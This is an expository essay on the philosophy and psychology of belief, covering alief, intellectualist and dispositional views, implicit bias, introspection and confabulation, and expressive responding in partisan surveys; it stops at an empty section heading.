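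The best evidence for the theory comes from studies of what people do with information they know to be false. In the robbery study, distracted readers gave the robber a longer prison sentence when he was falsely described as having a gun. In 2018, Myrto Pantazi, Mikhail Kissine and Olivier Klein reported that false information affected people's memory and judgement even when nothing distracted them. This partly answers Peters's complaint that Spinozans rely too much on people who are distracted or rushed.

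But if undistracted people also fail to discard false information, as in the new finding, a lack of mental effort can't be the whole reason. Klaus Fiedler and colleagues had already found in 1996 that distraction did not make people more susceptible to false statements they read about a flat they had seen. People can also be influenced by a claim without believing it. Cohen's juror might let the defendant's earlier convictions sway her verdict without believing that they should count.

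To show that such people believe the false claim, an experimenter would have to find that it affects several of their responses. Readers who believed that the robber had a gun should expect the victim to have feared being shot, and should be surprised to hear that the police had looked for a knife. They should also say that the robber had a gun even when they could answer "I don't know". Each of these responses could have another explanation, but guessing would be a much less plausible explanation if they all occurred together.

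Researchers who study beliefs with questionnaires face a version of the same problem, because people often agree with statements regardless of their content. Psychologists have used Gilbert's theory to explain this habit, arguing that respondents believe a statement when they read it and don't always bother to reject it. Respondents may also be guessing or rushing to finish. Researchers can guard against all three by including some statements together with their opposites. If a respondent agrees both that most people can be trusted and that most people can't, her answers are little evidence of what she believed beforehand.

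## What does a person believe when words and conduct disagree?

Including statements together with their opposites in a questionnaire can expose contradictions among a respondent's answers, but not a conflict between consistent, sincere answers and the way she lives. Philosophers discuss many cases of this conflict, and three are useful to compare because they differ in how much of the person's conduct goes against what they say.

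In 2007, a glass walkway opened that juts out 70 feet over the Grand Canyon. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) quotes a newspaper report of a woman who gripped the side with one hand and a security guard with the other, and didn't dare move to the middle. Suppose she trembles but sincerely says the walkway is safe. She chose to step onto it, which hardly anyone would do if they seriously doubted it would hold.

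Ben feels no such fear. He read that the bridge on his way to work was closed, then drove toward it two mornings in a row. But his mistake affects his planning as well as his driving. Schwitzgebel adds that Ben forgets to allow extra time for the journey and persuades his spouse to collect the dry cleaning, although his new route goes right past the cleaner's.

*The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2017) describes Daniel, a left-leaning graduate student who insists that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as lawyers and professors. He argues about it with his uncle and makes a point of tipping well. But when he tells someone clearing tables at a diner that the job is just as valuable as writing philosophy, it sounds false to both of them. He defers to doctors and engineers without trying. If he saw a labourer stretched out in an exit row on a plane and an engineer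 cramped in a middle seat, he might briefly feel that something was wrong. Daniel knows or suspects all this about himself, so we can't explain his conduct by saying that he hasn't noticed it.

Philosophers have given four main answers to what such people believe. In Ben's case, they come out as follows:

| | Does he believe that the bridge is closed? | Does he believe that it is open? |
| --- | --- | --- |
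| **Intellectualism** | Yes | No |
| **Conduct-based view** | No | Yes |
| **Fragmentation** | Yes, in one store of beliefs | Yes, in another |
| **In-between view** | Neither clearly yes nor clearly no | Neither clearly yes nor clearly no |

### Alief

Intellectualists think sincerely endorsing a claim is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it, so they hold that all three people believe what they say. Cohen's definition of belief implies the same. If so, something other than belief must explain how these people act.

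Gendler (2008) calls that something "alief", which *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* describes as roughly an innate or habitual tendency to respond in a particular way to how things appear. A typical alief combines a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. On the walkway, these are the sight of a sheer drop, fear and an urge to retreat. The three occur together, whereas a belief leads people to act only in combination with what they want.

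Gendler argues that more familiar explanations fail. The visitor isn't trying to deceive anyone, and she isn't privately unsure, since she would be just as certain of the glass if the drop were five feet. She also hasn't forgotten that the walkway is solid, or she would do far more than hesitate. Gendler once left her wallet at home and had to borrow cash from a friend. While thanking him and explaining that she had no wallet, she was feeling around in her bag for the wallet to put the money in.

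Her most striking evidence comes from the psychologist Paul Rozin. His subjects watched sugar go into two bottles, then themselves labelled one "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide". They were reluctant to eat from the second bottle, though they knew this was foolish. In a follow-up four years later, one label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison". People were still reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from that bottle, though somewhat less so. They can hardly have believed that it contained cyanide, and the label prompted them to imagine that it didn't. Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" triggered an alief even with "not" in front of it.

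A Spinozan would say that the subjects briefly believed the bottle contained cyanide, because they had to think of it as poison to understand the label. But people who are neither rushed nor distracted should soon reject such a belief, and Rozin's subjects had plenty of time, so Gendler's explanation seems better here. She also relied on experiments by John Bargh and others in which words or images seemed to change people's behaviour without their noticing. Other laboratories have since failed to reproduce some of the best-known results, so cases like the walkway and the bottles are a safer basis for her view.

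Aaron Zimmerman supports intellectualism by pointing to how we treat people like Ben. It would be odd to call Ben ignorant or to give him arguments that the bridge is closed. Schwitzgebel replies that we might well remind Ben of the email, or scold him for thinking that the bridge was still open. So only some of the reactions that suit a person who believes the bridge is open also suit Ben.

### Does only speech respond to evidence?

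According to the main argument for intellectualism, beliefs should change with the evidence and combine with other beliefs to produce conclusions. If only the states behind speech and conscious judgement do these things, only those states are beliefs. The visitor would stop calling the walkway safe if an engineer told her that the glass had cracked, but an engineer's assurances would not stop her trembling. Helton reports in *The Revisability View of Belief* that philosophers widely accept that a belief must respond to evidence in some way.

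Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, accepts that beliefs must respond to some evidence but denies that only verbal states do. Several of his examples show how unresponsive sincere speech can be:

- Bob, a baseball fielder, sees the ball leave the bat but can't say where it will land. He nevertheless runs to the right place and catches it, so the evidence of his eyes reaches his legs and not his tongue.
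- Sam, a teenager, says that he needn't work hard to get a good job. He would change his mind if his friends told him that the job market had become tougher, but not if his family told him exactly the same thing.
- Rich says that there is nothing wrong with eating meat. No description of a slaughterhouse changes what he says, though a visit to one would.
- Thomas, a student, has read a watertight proof that there are different sizes of infinity. He has to go through it several times before he believes the result.

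Reflection doesn't always help either. In one experiment, basketball experts who had to analyse their reasons before predicting a game's result did worse than those who simply predicted it. In another, people who listed reasons before predicting how long their relationship would last were less accurate than those who didn't.

Conduct, meanwhile, can be quite responsive. Ben turns back when he sees the diversion signs, and after a few mistakes he will probably stop taking the old route. If he wants a bagel on the way, he will take a route past the deli, so whatever steers him combines with his other aims and his knowledge of the town. Marley-Payne also describes a rally from the 2006 Wimbledon final. Roger Federer hit three backhands down the line to keep Rafael Nadal on one side of the court, then hit two hard shots to the other side and finished the point with a sharp angle. He used what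 he knew about Nadal's speed but had no time to deliberate.

Stephen Stich gave an example to show that hidden states don't combine with beliefs to produce new ones. A linguist believes that if a certain grammatical rule holds, Noam Chomsky is mistaken. Her mind may use that rule whenever she understands a sentence, but she can't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because she doesn't know that the rule holds. Marley-Payne agrees that the hidden rule isn't a belief, but points out that information people can put into words sometimes fails to combine too. For example, many people can't think of a four-letter English word ending in "-eny", even though they can spell "deny" when asked.

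These examples refute the claim that a sharp line separates speech from conduct. Schwitzgebel, who agrees with most of Marley-Payne's paper, notes in a commentary that intellectualists could still make the weaker claim that the verbal side of the mind is substantially more responsive. They would then have to say how much responsiveness belief requires and why.

The counterexamples also work better for Ben than for the visitor. Marley-Payne suggests that the visitor might stop trembling if she jumped up and down and saw that the glass held. But fear often fades with exposure alone, so this wouldn't show that her fear responds to evidence. To show that, one would have to compare her with a visitor who stood still on the glass for just as long. The "not poison" label is also a clear case of a state failing to respond to a sentence's meaning, and Marley-Payne himself allows that some of what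 Gendler calls alief is too crude to be belief. The argument from evidence therefore gives good reason to deny that the visitor believes she is in danger, but much less reason to deny that Ben in some sense takes the bridge to be open.

### Believing what one acts on, or both

David Hunter defends the conduct-based view for some cases. He thinks people can have "alienated" beliefs, which they judge to be false. On this view, Daniel believes that low-paid workers deserve less respect but repudiates that belief, much as a smoker may crave a cigarette and wish he didn't. This captures what matters to the person clearing tables. But "I believe that poor people deserve less respect, but that belief is false" sounds almost as absurd as Moore's sentence about the rain. Schwitzgebel raises the more serious objection that believing something partly means treating it as true in argument and reflection,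 so anyone who repudiates a belief already lacks part of what it takes to have it.

Others say the person has both beliefs. Brie Gertler seems to take this view, and it fits the theory that people store their beliefs in separate fragments. Frankish, in a commentary on Marley-Payne's paper, asks how two flatly contradictory beliefs could survive for long in a mind that draws inferences. He answers that, on his two-level theory of the mind, one belief belongs to a reflective system and the other to a non-reflective one, and that the two systems draw inferences largely separately.

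Frankish stresses that reflective and non-reflective beliefs can each influence both what people say and what they do. He uses Schwitzgebel's example of Juliet, a white professor who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent but tends to give black students lower marks. Her reflective belief may lead her to campaign for fairer grading, while her non-reflective belief may lead her to remark that a particular student isn't very bright. If Frankish is right, someone who wants to know about Juliet's non-reflective beliefs could learn much more by listening to her unguarded comments about individuals than by asking for her views on race.

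Marley-Payne replies that two systems are too few, because snap judgements also conflict with considered ones, and mental images with verbal descriptions. He proposes that people believe things relative to tasks. Ben would believe, relative to answering questions, that the bridge is closed and, relative to driving to work, that it is open. This view may be too flexible. If we can introduce a new task whenever someone's behaviour changes, attributing a belief for one task does little to help us predict what the person will do in the next.

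Fragmentation explains Ben's case well. He stored what the email said, but he doesn't retrieve it when he follows his usual routine to work, and he remembers it only when he sees the bridge. Fragmentation explains Daniel's case less well, since he can think about his principles and notice his condescension at the same moment without either going away.

### In-between belief

On Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, a person can have only some of the tendencies that make up a belief, so he thinks it is a mistake to look for a yes or a no. He compares Juliet to a computer that hardly ever crashes except after a print job. Whether to call it stable depends on why one asks. It is stable enough for a child who wants to play games on a plane, but not for a friend who needs to print a dissertation. Similarly, "She believes that the races are equally intelligent" is a fair answer for someone who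 wonders which side Juliet will take in a debate, but a poor one for a black student deciding whether to take her class.

Darrell Rowbottom suggests that people like Juliet switch between beliefs as their circumstances change. Schwitzgebel asks what, on this view, she would believe about race while mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. She may also show both attitudes at once, as when she marks a black student's essay on racial equality and agrees with its conclusion but underrates the essay.

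The in-between view doesn't apply to everyone who hesitates. Schwitzgebel grants that a person who trembles on a glass floor still believes it will hold, because her fear is a narrow exception and the rest of her thinking fits what she says. For example, she doesn't infer that other visitors are about to die. Juliet's and Daniel's departures from their stated views are much broader and include many judgements about particular people.

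Ben's case is harder for this view to explain. It seems natural to say that he knows the bridge is closed, and most philosophers think that knowledge requires belief. Schwitzgebel, who thinks that knowledge is a capacity and belief is a tendency, accepts that Ben knows it all along but denies that he fully believes it. Ben can use the information but tends not to. Readers who find knowledge without full belief hard to accept may prefer to explain his case by fragmentation, or may say that he believes the bridge is closed whenever he thinks of it and then stops believing it.

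### Choosing what to call belief

Schwitzgebel doesn't think the facts about Daniel force us to choose one description. He argues that philosophers should adopt pragmatism about belief, which makes full belief depend on conduct as well as words, because it is the better choice in practice. "Belief" is one of the most important words in philosophy, so he thinks it should name the most important thing it plausibly could. He thinks that thing is how people live in general, since "It's easy to talk. It's hard to change your life." The word "judgement" can cover what people sincerely endorse.

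Schwitzgebel also thinks that intellectualism makes people too comfortable. If endorsing equality were enough for believing in it, Daniel could check whether he believed in it by asking himself whether he agreed. Under pragmatism, he has to look at whom he listens to and whose approval he wants. Ordinary speech gives pragmatism some support. Daniel's grandmother might ask whether he *really* believes that poor people deserve equal respect, given how he acts. Schwitzgebel also imagines Daniel at sixty, after years of insecure teaching and bad jobs under horrible bosses, saying that at thirty he hadn't believed it deep down.

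Gendler, Zimmerman and Karen Jones have worried that telling Daniel he doesn't believe in equal respect would only make him defensive. He might change more readily if he were told that of course he believes in it but has some habits that don't fit. Schwitzgebel answers that the evidence about confronting people with their prejudices is mixed, and that pragmatists needn't tell Daniel that he lacks the belief, only that his attitude is divided. Marley-Payne adds that the effects on people who face prejudice also count, and that they may find it easier to organise against it if they can call it a belief.

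Another objection is that philosophers could keep "belief" for what people endorse and study their conduct under a different name, which is roughly what Gendler does with "alief". Schwitzgebel accepts this in principle, but guesses that philosophers would pay more attention to conduct if their central term covered it. His argument therefore depends on a prediction about how philosophers respond to vocabulary, and he offers little evidence for it.

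Pragmatism also gives little guidance about beliefs that never affect conduct. A commenter on Marley-Payne's paper mentions occasionalism, the doctrine that God directly causes everything that seems to have an ordinary cause. Someone who accepts it may behave exactly like someone who rejects it, except when talking about philosophy. A pragmatist can treat this belief like the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena, for which nearly all the relevant conduct is talking and reasoning.

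A listener can predict from what Daniel says how he will vote and argue, but not how he will speak to the person clearing his table. These predictions are the same however philosophers use the word "believe."

### Are implicit biases associations, beliefs or imaginings?

Psychologists have tried to measure attitudes like Daniel's and Juliet's directly. The best-known tool is the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and faces as fast as they can. Many people are slower when positive words share a button with black faces than when they share one with white faces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* explains that such measures rely less on introspection and are harder to answer strategically. One review found a correlation of 0.24 between implicit and explicit attitudes, so the two often diverge.

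The usual view is that an implicit bias is an association, which links two ideas or links an idea to a good or bad feeling. People acquire these associations through repeated exposure. Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, derives a test from this view. If the view is right, biases should weaken when people stop encountering the two things together or encounter the opposite pairing, but rational argument should make no difference.

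Mandelbaum argues that biases fail this test and are unconscious beliefs. *Biased by our imaginings* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2018) reviews the experiments on both sides. In a study by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, people had positive implicit attitudes toward a stranger who was disliked by someone they themselves disliked. This suggests that they had represented who disliked whom, because merely associating the stranger with the disliked person and that person's hostility should have made them dislike the stranger too. Other studies found that implicit biases respond to the strength of an argument and to what a person's peers think.

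Another of Gawronski's studies points the other way. Racial bias fell when people practised saying "yes" to pairings that went against a stereotype, such as a black face with "educated". But it rose when they practised saying "no" to stereotypical pairings, such as a black face with "dishonest". Saying "no" should weaken a belief, whereas an association might grow stronger every time the two ideas occur together.

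Neil Levy argues in *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* that implicit biases are neither associations nor beliefs. He agrees with Mandelbaum that they support transitions that resemble inferences, but he thinks they do so too patchily to count as beliefs, and he calls them "patchy endorsements". He points to a study in which people with more implicit racial bias made less eye contact with a black interviewer and blinked more, and it is hard to see how reasoning from a belief could lead to blinking.

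Marley-Payne suggests that biases respond to evidence, citing studies in which bias fell after people saw pictures of admired black people or shared a room with a black student. These studies don't help much in this dispute, because an associationist can explain the results as new associations. Byrd (2019) goes further in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, arguing that even if some methods of reducing bias work without relying on association, both the associative view and its rival would be false.

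Sullivan-Bissett proposes that implicit biases are unconscious imaginings. When someone with a bias against women meets a woman, he might unconsciously imagine a weak woman, or imagine a woman and then weakness. Imaginings don't have to fit the evidence or agree with what a person believes, so a committed egalitarian can have them without contradicting himself. They can also take the form of images, propositions or chains of associations, so the theory can accommodate both sets of experiments. This flexibility is an advantage if there are several kinds of implicit bias, as Sullivan-Bissett thinks. But we can't use the theory to predict whether an argument will reduce a given bias until we know which form that bias takes.

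Nanay (2021), in *Implicit Bias as Mental Imagery*, defends a narrower view on which the state is always mental imagery. Holroyd, in *What Do We Want from a Model of Implicit Cognition?*, assessed five other accounts, including those of Levy, Mandelbaum, Gendler and Schwitzgebel, and found all five inadequate. Mandelbaum says that readers may substitute "structured thoughts" for "belief". His main claim is that biases have parts that combine as the parts of a sentence do, and the enemy-of-my-enemy result is good evidence that some biases have this structure.

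### How well do implicit measures predict behaviour?

These theories all try to explain biased behaviour, so it matters how closely the measured states are connected with what people do. Sullivan-Bissett cites a study in which implicit test scores predicted subtle racist behaviour better than explicit attitudes did. She also mentions a video game in which people were quicker to "shoot" armed men if the men were black, and an experiment in which people preferred a CV with a man's name to an identical one with a woman's. The last two results show that people discriminate on average, but not that a person's implicit test score predicts whether she will discriminate.

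Later reviews have raised doubts about that. In 2009, Anthony Greenwald, who invented the Implicit Association Test, and his colleagues reported an average correlation of about 0.24 between racial versions of the test and behaviour or judgement. Frederick Oswald and colleagues put the figure at about 0.15 in 2013 and found that the tests predicted no better than simple questionnaires. A correlation of 0.15 means that scores account for about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour (0.15² ≈ 0.02). Greenwald and colleagues replied that effects of this size can still matter a great deal when they affect many people, or the same people repeatedly.

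In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies of attempts to change implicit bias. Many procedures shifted people's scores on tests of implicit bias, but these shifts did not lead to changes in behaviour. If the states behind the scores caused much of what people do, changing them should have changed behaviour too. The tests may be too noisy to reveal the effect, since a person's score can differ considerably from one day to the next, and most of the studies measured only short-term changes. Or the states may matter less than philosophers assumed when they made implicit bias their main example.

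Daniel's condescension is real in either case, because people can observe it without any test. But a delay of a few hundred milliseconds in a sorting task doesn't show what he truly believes, and watching him in restaurants for a month would reveal much more.

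## How reliable are people's reports of their own beliefs?

A researcher who can't watch Daniel in restaurants for a month will probably ask him what he believes. His answer can mislead her if he doesn't know what he believes, or if he knows but says something else. These problems need different remedies, since promising Daniel anonymity might make him more honest but wouldn't help him know what he believes.

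It also matters whether Daniel is making a claim about workers or about himself. He can say "Low-paid workers deserve respect" without thinking about his own mind, but "I believe that low-paid workers deserve respect" is a claim about what he believes. People treat the two statements as nearly interchangeable, and one account of how we know our own beliefs explains why.

### Looking at the world to find out what one thinks

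Gareth Evans pointed out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that when someone asks a man whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he will think about armies and alliances rather than search his mind for an opinion. He would do the same if asked whether there will be a third world war. Philosophers call this the transparency method. To answer "Do I believe that p?", a person considers whether p, and if she concludes that p, she says that she believes it.

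Alex Byrne argues that this method works, although it looks like a bad inference because the shop may close at six without anyone believing that it does. Ann can infer "I believe that the shop closes at six" from "the shop closes at six" only if she thinks the shop closes at six, and in that case she does believe it. Her report is therefore true even if the shop closes at five. Schwitzgebel recounts that Byrne calls such reports "self-verifying".

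Richard Moran explains the method differently in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He thinks a rational person can answer for her beliefs because it is up to her to make up her mind. He contrasts her with a patient in psychoanalysis who accepts, on her analyst's evidence, that she believes someone has betrayed her. When she considers whether that person betrayed her, she finds no reason to think so. She may be right that she has the belief, but she knows about it from evidence, much as her analyst does.

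The method is more reliable for present judgements than for standing beliefs. Suppose someone asks Ann whether she believes that Peru has more people than Chile. She has never considered it, but she remembers that Lima is enormous and decides that Peru does. If she now says she believes it, she is right, but she may not have believed it a minute ago and may not believe it next week. Nishi Shah and David Velleman suggested in 2005 that someone who wants to know what she *already* thinks should put the question to herself and notice her first answer, without reasoning about it, because reasoning might change the state she is trying to find out about. That helps when the first answer comes from memory, as Kai's answer about snails would. But a first answer can also be a guess, and people can't always tell whether they are remembering or guessing.

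The method is even less helpful if belief depends on conduct. Schwitzgebel describes Nancy, who sincerely says that her underachieving adult son will soon be one of his company's top salespeople, though much of her other behaviour is more pessimistic. If she asks herself whether he will succeed, she will answer "yes" and report that she believes it, without considering her pessimistic behaviour. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich think such reports are trivially easy to produce, since the mind need only find a sentence in the "belief box" and put "I believe that" in front of it. Schwitzgebel observes that the easier philosophers make self-knowledge sound, the more they invite intellectualism about belief.

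### Interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers denies that people have direct access even to their present judgements. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that we learn what we think by interpreting ourselves, using the same ability we use to interpret other people. We draw on what we perceive, including our own behaviour, and on what we sense inwardly, such as feelings, mental images and silent speech. If the words "the shop closes at six" run through Ann's head, she still has to interpret them as a judgement rather than, say, a line she is rehearsing. She does this so quickly that she doesn't notice. She has more evidence than an onlooker, who can't hear her silent speech, but both learn what she thinks by interpreting evidence.

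Carruthers can agree with Evans that Ann answers questions about her beliefs by thinking about the world. He would add that she experiences the result as an inner sentence or image, which she must then interpret.

Some of the evidence comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. When Michael Gazzaniga's team flashed the word "walk" so that only the right half of a patient's brain received it, the patient got up to leave. When the researchers asked why, he immediately said he was going to get a Coke, even though the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had no information about the word. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false explanation without noticing that one is making it up.

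Nichols and Stich can reply that such patients show only that people sometimes interpret themselves, perhaps when direct access fails. Carruthers answers that these patients can't tell their invented explanations from genuine ones, so feeling as if we have direct access is no evidence that we do. His point seems right, but it doesn't show that direct access never occurs.

Work by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt seems harder for Carruthers to explain. Hurlburt gave people beepers and asked what was in their minds when the beeper sounded. Some reported definite thoughts without any words or images, which seems to leave nothing to interpret. Carruthers cites a shopper who was looking at a box of breakfast cereal and reported wondering, wordlessly, whether to buy it. He replies that anyone watching her would have guessed the same. This reply works for the shopper, but much less well for someone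 who reports a wordless thought about her sister while waiting for a bus.

### Reasons for choices that people didn't make

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, collects the classic evidence that healthy people confabulate. In one study, 52 shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 12 per cent of shoppers chose the leftmost, 17 and 31 per cent the next two, and 40 per cent the rightmost. Shoppers praised the knit or weave of the pair they had picked. Nobody mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

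In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon", which was meant to prompt the answer "Tide" when they later named a detergent. Pairs like this roughly doubled the share of students who gave the intended answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard a description of such a situation tended to name the same influences as the people in it. They concluded that people explain their own behaviour with common-sense theories, which an outsider can apply just as well.

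Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the students could hardly have detected such influences, because each student learned only one list and couldn't know how others had answered after learning a different one. And if the shoppers comparing stockings examined the pairs from left to right and favoured the last pair they handled, then those who denied that *position* mattered were arguably correct.

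These studies also concern people's reports of why they chose something, not of what they believed. Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know more than observers do about their own feelings, evaluations and plans. A shopper who said "I think this pair is the best" may have reported her opinion accurately and been wrong only about why she held it.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people would defend a choice they hadn't made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once on about 13 per cent of these trials, and on no more than 26 per cent when those who said afterwards that they had suspected something were included. One man explained that he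 liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

Preferences between two strangers' faces are trivial, so in 2012 the team tested moral opinions. They gave 160 people a survey in which a hidden patch of paper replaced two statements with their opposites after people had rated them, but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail might now appear to have agreed that they shouldn't. When people went back over their answers, 69 per cent missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the view they had just rejected.

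These people may have had moral beliefs but trusted the sheet, as most of us would trust our own handwriting. If so, they treated the sheet as evidence about themselves, which fits Carruthers's view. Someone who used the transparency method would have ignored the sheet and considered the issue again, which may be how some people caught the reversals.

Other experiments suggest that people's reports can be made more accurate, but also that a mistaken report can become true because the person comes to believe what she thinks she said. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the task with photographs, but first had a trained interviewer help some people describe in detail how they had chosen. These people detected 80 per cent of the swaps. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and others in the Swedish group altered the political answers of 140 people, who corrected only about half of the changes.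 A week later, people's views had moved towards the false answers, and had moved considerably further if they had given arguments for them.

### What a "yes" is worth

People who know perfectly well what they believe may still not say it. How much this matters depends mostly on the people who *don't* believe the claim, as an invented example shows. In a town of 1,000 adults, 300 believe that the mayor takes bribes, and 90 per cent of them say so in a survey. That makes 270 sincere answers of "yes". Some of the 700 non-believers also say "yes", perhaps because they dislike the mayor:

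| | 20% of non-believers say "yes" | 60% of non-believers say "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **"Yes" from believers** | 270 | 270 |
| **"Yes" from non-believers** | 140 | 420 |
| **All "yes" answers** | 410 | 690 |
| **Chance that a "yes" comes from a believer** | 270/410 = 66% | 270/690 = 39% |

Before a resident answers, the probability that they believe the claim is 30 per cent. A "yes" raises it to 66 per cent in the first case but only to 39 per cent in the second, where most people who say "yes" don't believe the claim. If non-believers said "yes" as often as believers, the answer would leave the probability at 30 per cent. Asking again wouldn't help much, since anyone who says "yes" to annoy the mayor will probably say it again.

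Survey researchers need to know how often people affirm things they don't believe. Political scientists in the United States have tried to measure this because Democrats and Republicans give very different answers even to factual questions. They use the term "expressive responding" for giving answers that are more partisan than one's actual beliefs.

### Paying for accuracy

One way to discourage expressive answers is to make them expensive. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, an early version of an article they published in 2015, set out how this should work. Suppose a Democrat must choose between an answer that flatters her party and one that flatters the Republicans, and she gives the first a probability p of being correct. She values an answer by how likely it is to be true, gets an extra benefit c from cheering for her party, and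 receives a payment I if she is right. She gives the answer that flatters Democrats when

(1 + I)p + c > (1 + I)(1 − p), or equivalently c > (1 + I)(1 − 2p).

Suppose c is 0.5 and p is 0.3, so she thinks the flattering answer is probably false. Without payment, the right-hand side is 0.4 and she cheers. With a payment of 1, it rises to 0.8 and she gives the answer she thinks is true. But if she has no idea which answer is correct, p is 0.5, the right-hand side is zero whatever the payment, and she still cheers. Paying for correct answers therefore doesn't change the responses of people who are aware that they don't know the answer. To change those, the researcher must also pay for "don't know" responses.

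In 2008, Bullock and colleagues asked 419 Democrats and Republicans about matters such as casualties in Iraq. For each correct answer, they gave some participants an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. This cut the gap between the parties' answers by 55 per cent, although the researchers estimated that a correct answer had an expected value of only about 17 cents. In a 2012 experiment, paying for correct answers cut the gap by about 60 per cent, and paying for both correct answers and "don't know" cut it by about 80 per cent. Much of the apparent disagreement came from people who had no firm belief either way.

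Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked national samples about unemployment, the federal debt and similar subjects. Unpaid partisans made more errors that flattered their own party than errors that didn't, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. Paying $1 or $2 per correct answer reduced the gap to 6.1 points. In the second survey, some people instead read an appeal to answer as accurately as they could. This worked about as well as money, reducing the gap from 9.9 to 3.4 points.

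However, the appeal barely changed how many answers were correct (33.2 per cent without it and 33.5 per cent with it). People mostly swapped flattering errors for unflattering ones, so they can't all have been hiding the right answer. Prior and colleagues describe a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and infers that it must be high because a Republican is president. She isn't lying, and with more reason to be accurate, she might distrust that inference and make a different one. Payment would then change her judgement as well as her answer, and these experiments can't easily distinguish that from a change in her answer alone.

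People may report beliefs they don't hold. In January 2017, Donald Trump's press secretary claimed that Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Within days, Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 adults, as they describe in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (2017) and a 2018 journal article. Half the respondents saw unlabelled pictures of Trump's crowd and the visibly larger crowd at Barack Obama's inauguration, and were asked which had more people. Fifteen per cent of Trump voters answered wrongly, compared with 2 per cent of Clinton voters and 3 per cent of people who hadn't voted. The other half were asked which picture showed which inauguration, and 41 per cent of Trump voters got that wrong. Some of them may have believed their answer, since anyone who trusted the press secretary would assign the bigger crowd to Trump. Trust in the press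 secretary is a less likely explanation for the wrong answers to the first question, which required only comparing the pictures.

Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the study more than two years after the inauguration and found the same effect, though smaller. If 3 per cent of people get the question wrong through carelessness, about 12 per cent of Trump voters in the original survey answered insincerely. This is good evidence that insincere answers occur, but 85 per cent of Trump voters in that survey gave the correct answer even though it embarrassed their side.

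### How much is insincere?

More recent evidence suggests that insincerity explains only a modest share of partisan disagreement in most surveys. Pooled data from 44 American studies, with about 71,000 respondents, put the average gap between Democrats and Republicans at 19 per cent of the answer scale. Payments, appeals and similar measures to encourage sincere answers reduced the gap to about 14 per cent, a fall of about a quarter. The same fall could come from a few people exaggerating a lot or many exaggerating slightly, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of respondents were lying. The effects were not clearly larger among committed partisans or the better educated, though one would expect both groups to give more insincere answers in support of their party.

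Two experiments around Trump's return to office reached opposite conclusions. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked Americans to forecast inflation in September 2024 and again in March 2025. Among people paid a flat fee, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.7 to 11.6 per cent, while Republicans' fell from 6 to minus 2 per cent. Others could earn up to $10, paid a year later, if their forecasts proved accurate. This incentive shrank the gap between the parties' forecasts by about 70 per cent, and Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the disagreement was "cheap talk".

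Matthew Graham ran the other experiment in April and May 2025. More than 2,800 people predicted growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government hadn't yet released, so nobody could look up the answers (Dolan, 2025, *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*). Among unpaid respondents, Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats. Among those offered $2 for a correct prediction, the gap was 0.38, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Paid respondents spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, but the reasoning they wrote down was much the same. Graham concludes that the gap was mostly genuine.

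The bonus in the inflation study was larger, which may be part of the explanation. But people may also have had no settled belief about inflation a year ahead. Graham found that guesses about inflation were less stable than his respondents' general views of the economy. In Rholes and Wabitsch's data, payment also made forecasts within each party more alike, which would be expected whether people were thinking harder about an unfamiliar number or had stopped cheering for their party. A partisan can sincerely think the economy is going badly and still be largely guessing when they forecast 12 per cent inflation.

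Insincerity seems to explain very little of people's endorsement of the claim that the 2020 presidential election was stolen from Trump. In *The Big Lie*, Fahey (2022) found that encouraging people to be accurate did not reduce how often they endorsed false claims about the election. Graham and Yair (2023) conclude that nearly everyone who endorses the stolen-election claim believes it, though some only suspect that it is true. They also found that confident answers stayed the same over time, unlike answers about Trump's earlier claim that people had cast millions of illegal votes in 2016. This stability rules out guessing, but people who endorse the claim insincerely to support Trump could also answer consistently. R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Erik Nisbet surveyed people eight times during and after the 2020 election and reached a similar conclusion, according to *Do People Really Believe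 the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, a summary from Nisbet's research centre at Northwestern University, CCPP.

A "yes" to the question about the stolen election is therefore much better evidence of belief than a wrong answer about the photographs, even though some of the same people gave both. Researchers can also choose questions that give people less opportunity to express support for their party. *Economic evaluations and partisan faultfinding* uses Gallup's daily polls to show that people's answers about their own finances are less partisan than their answers about the national economy.

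### Professing a belief to show whose side one is on

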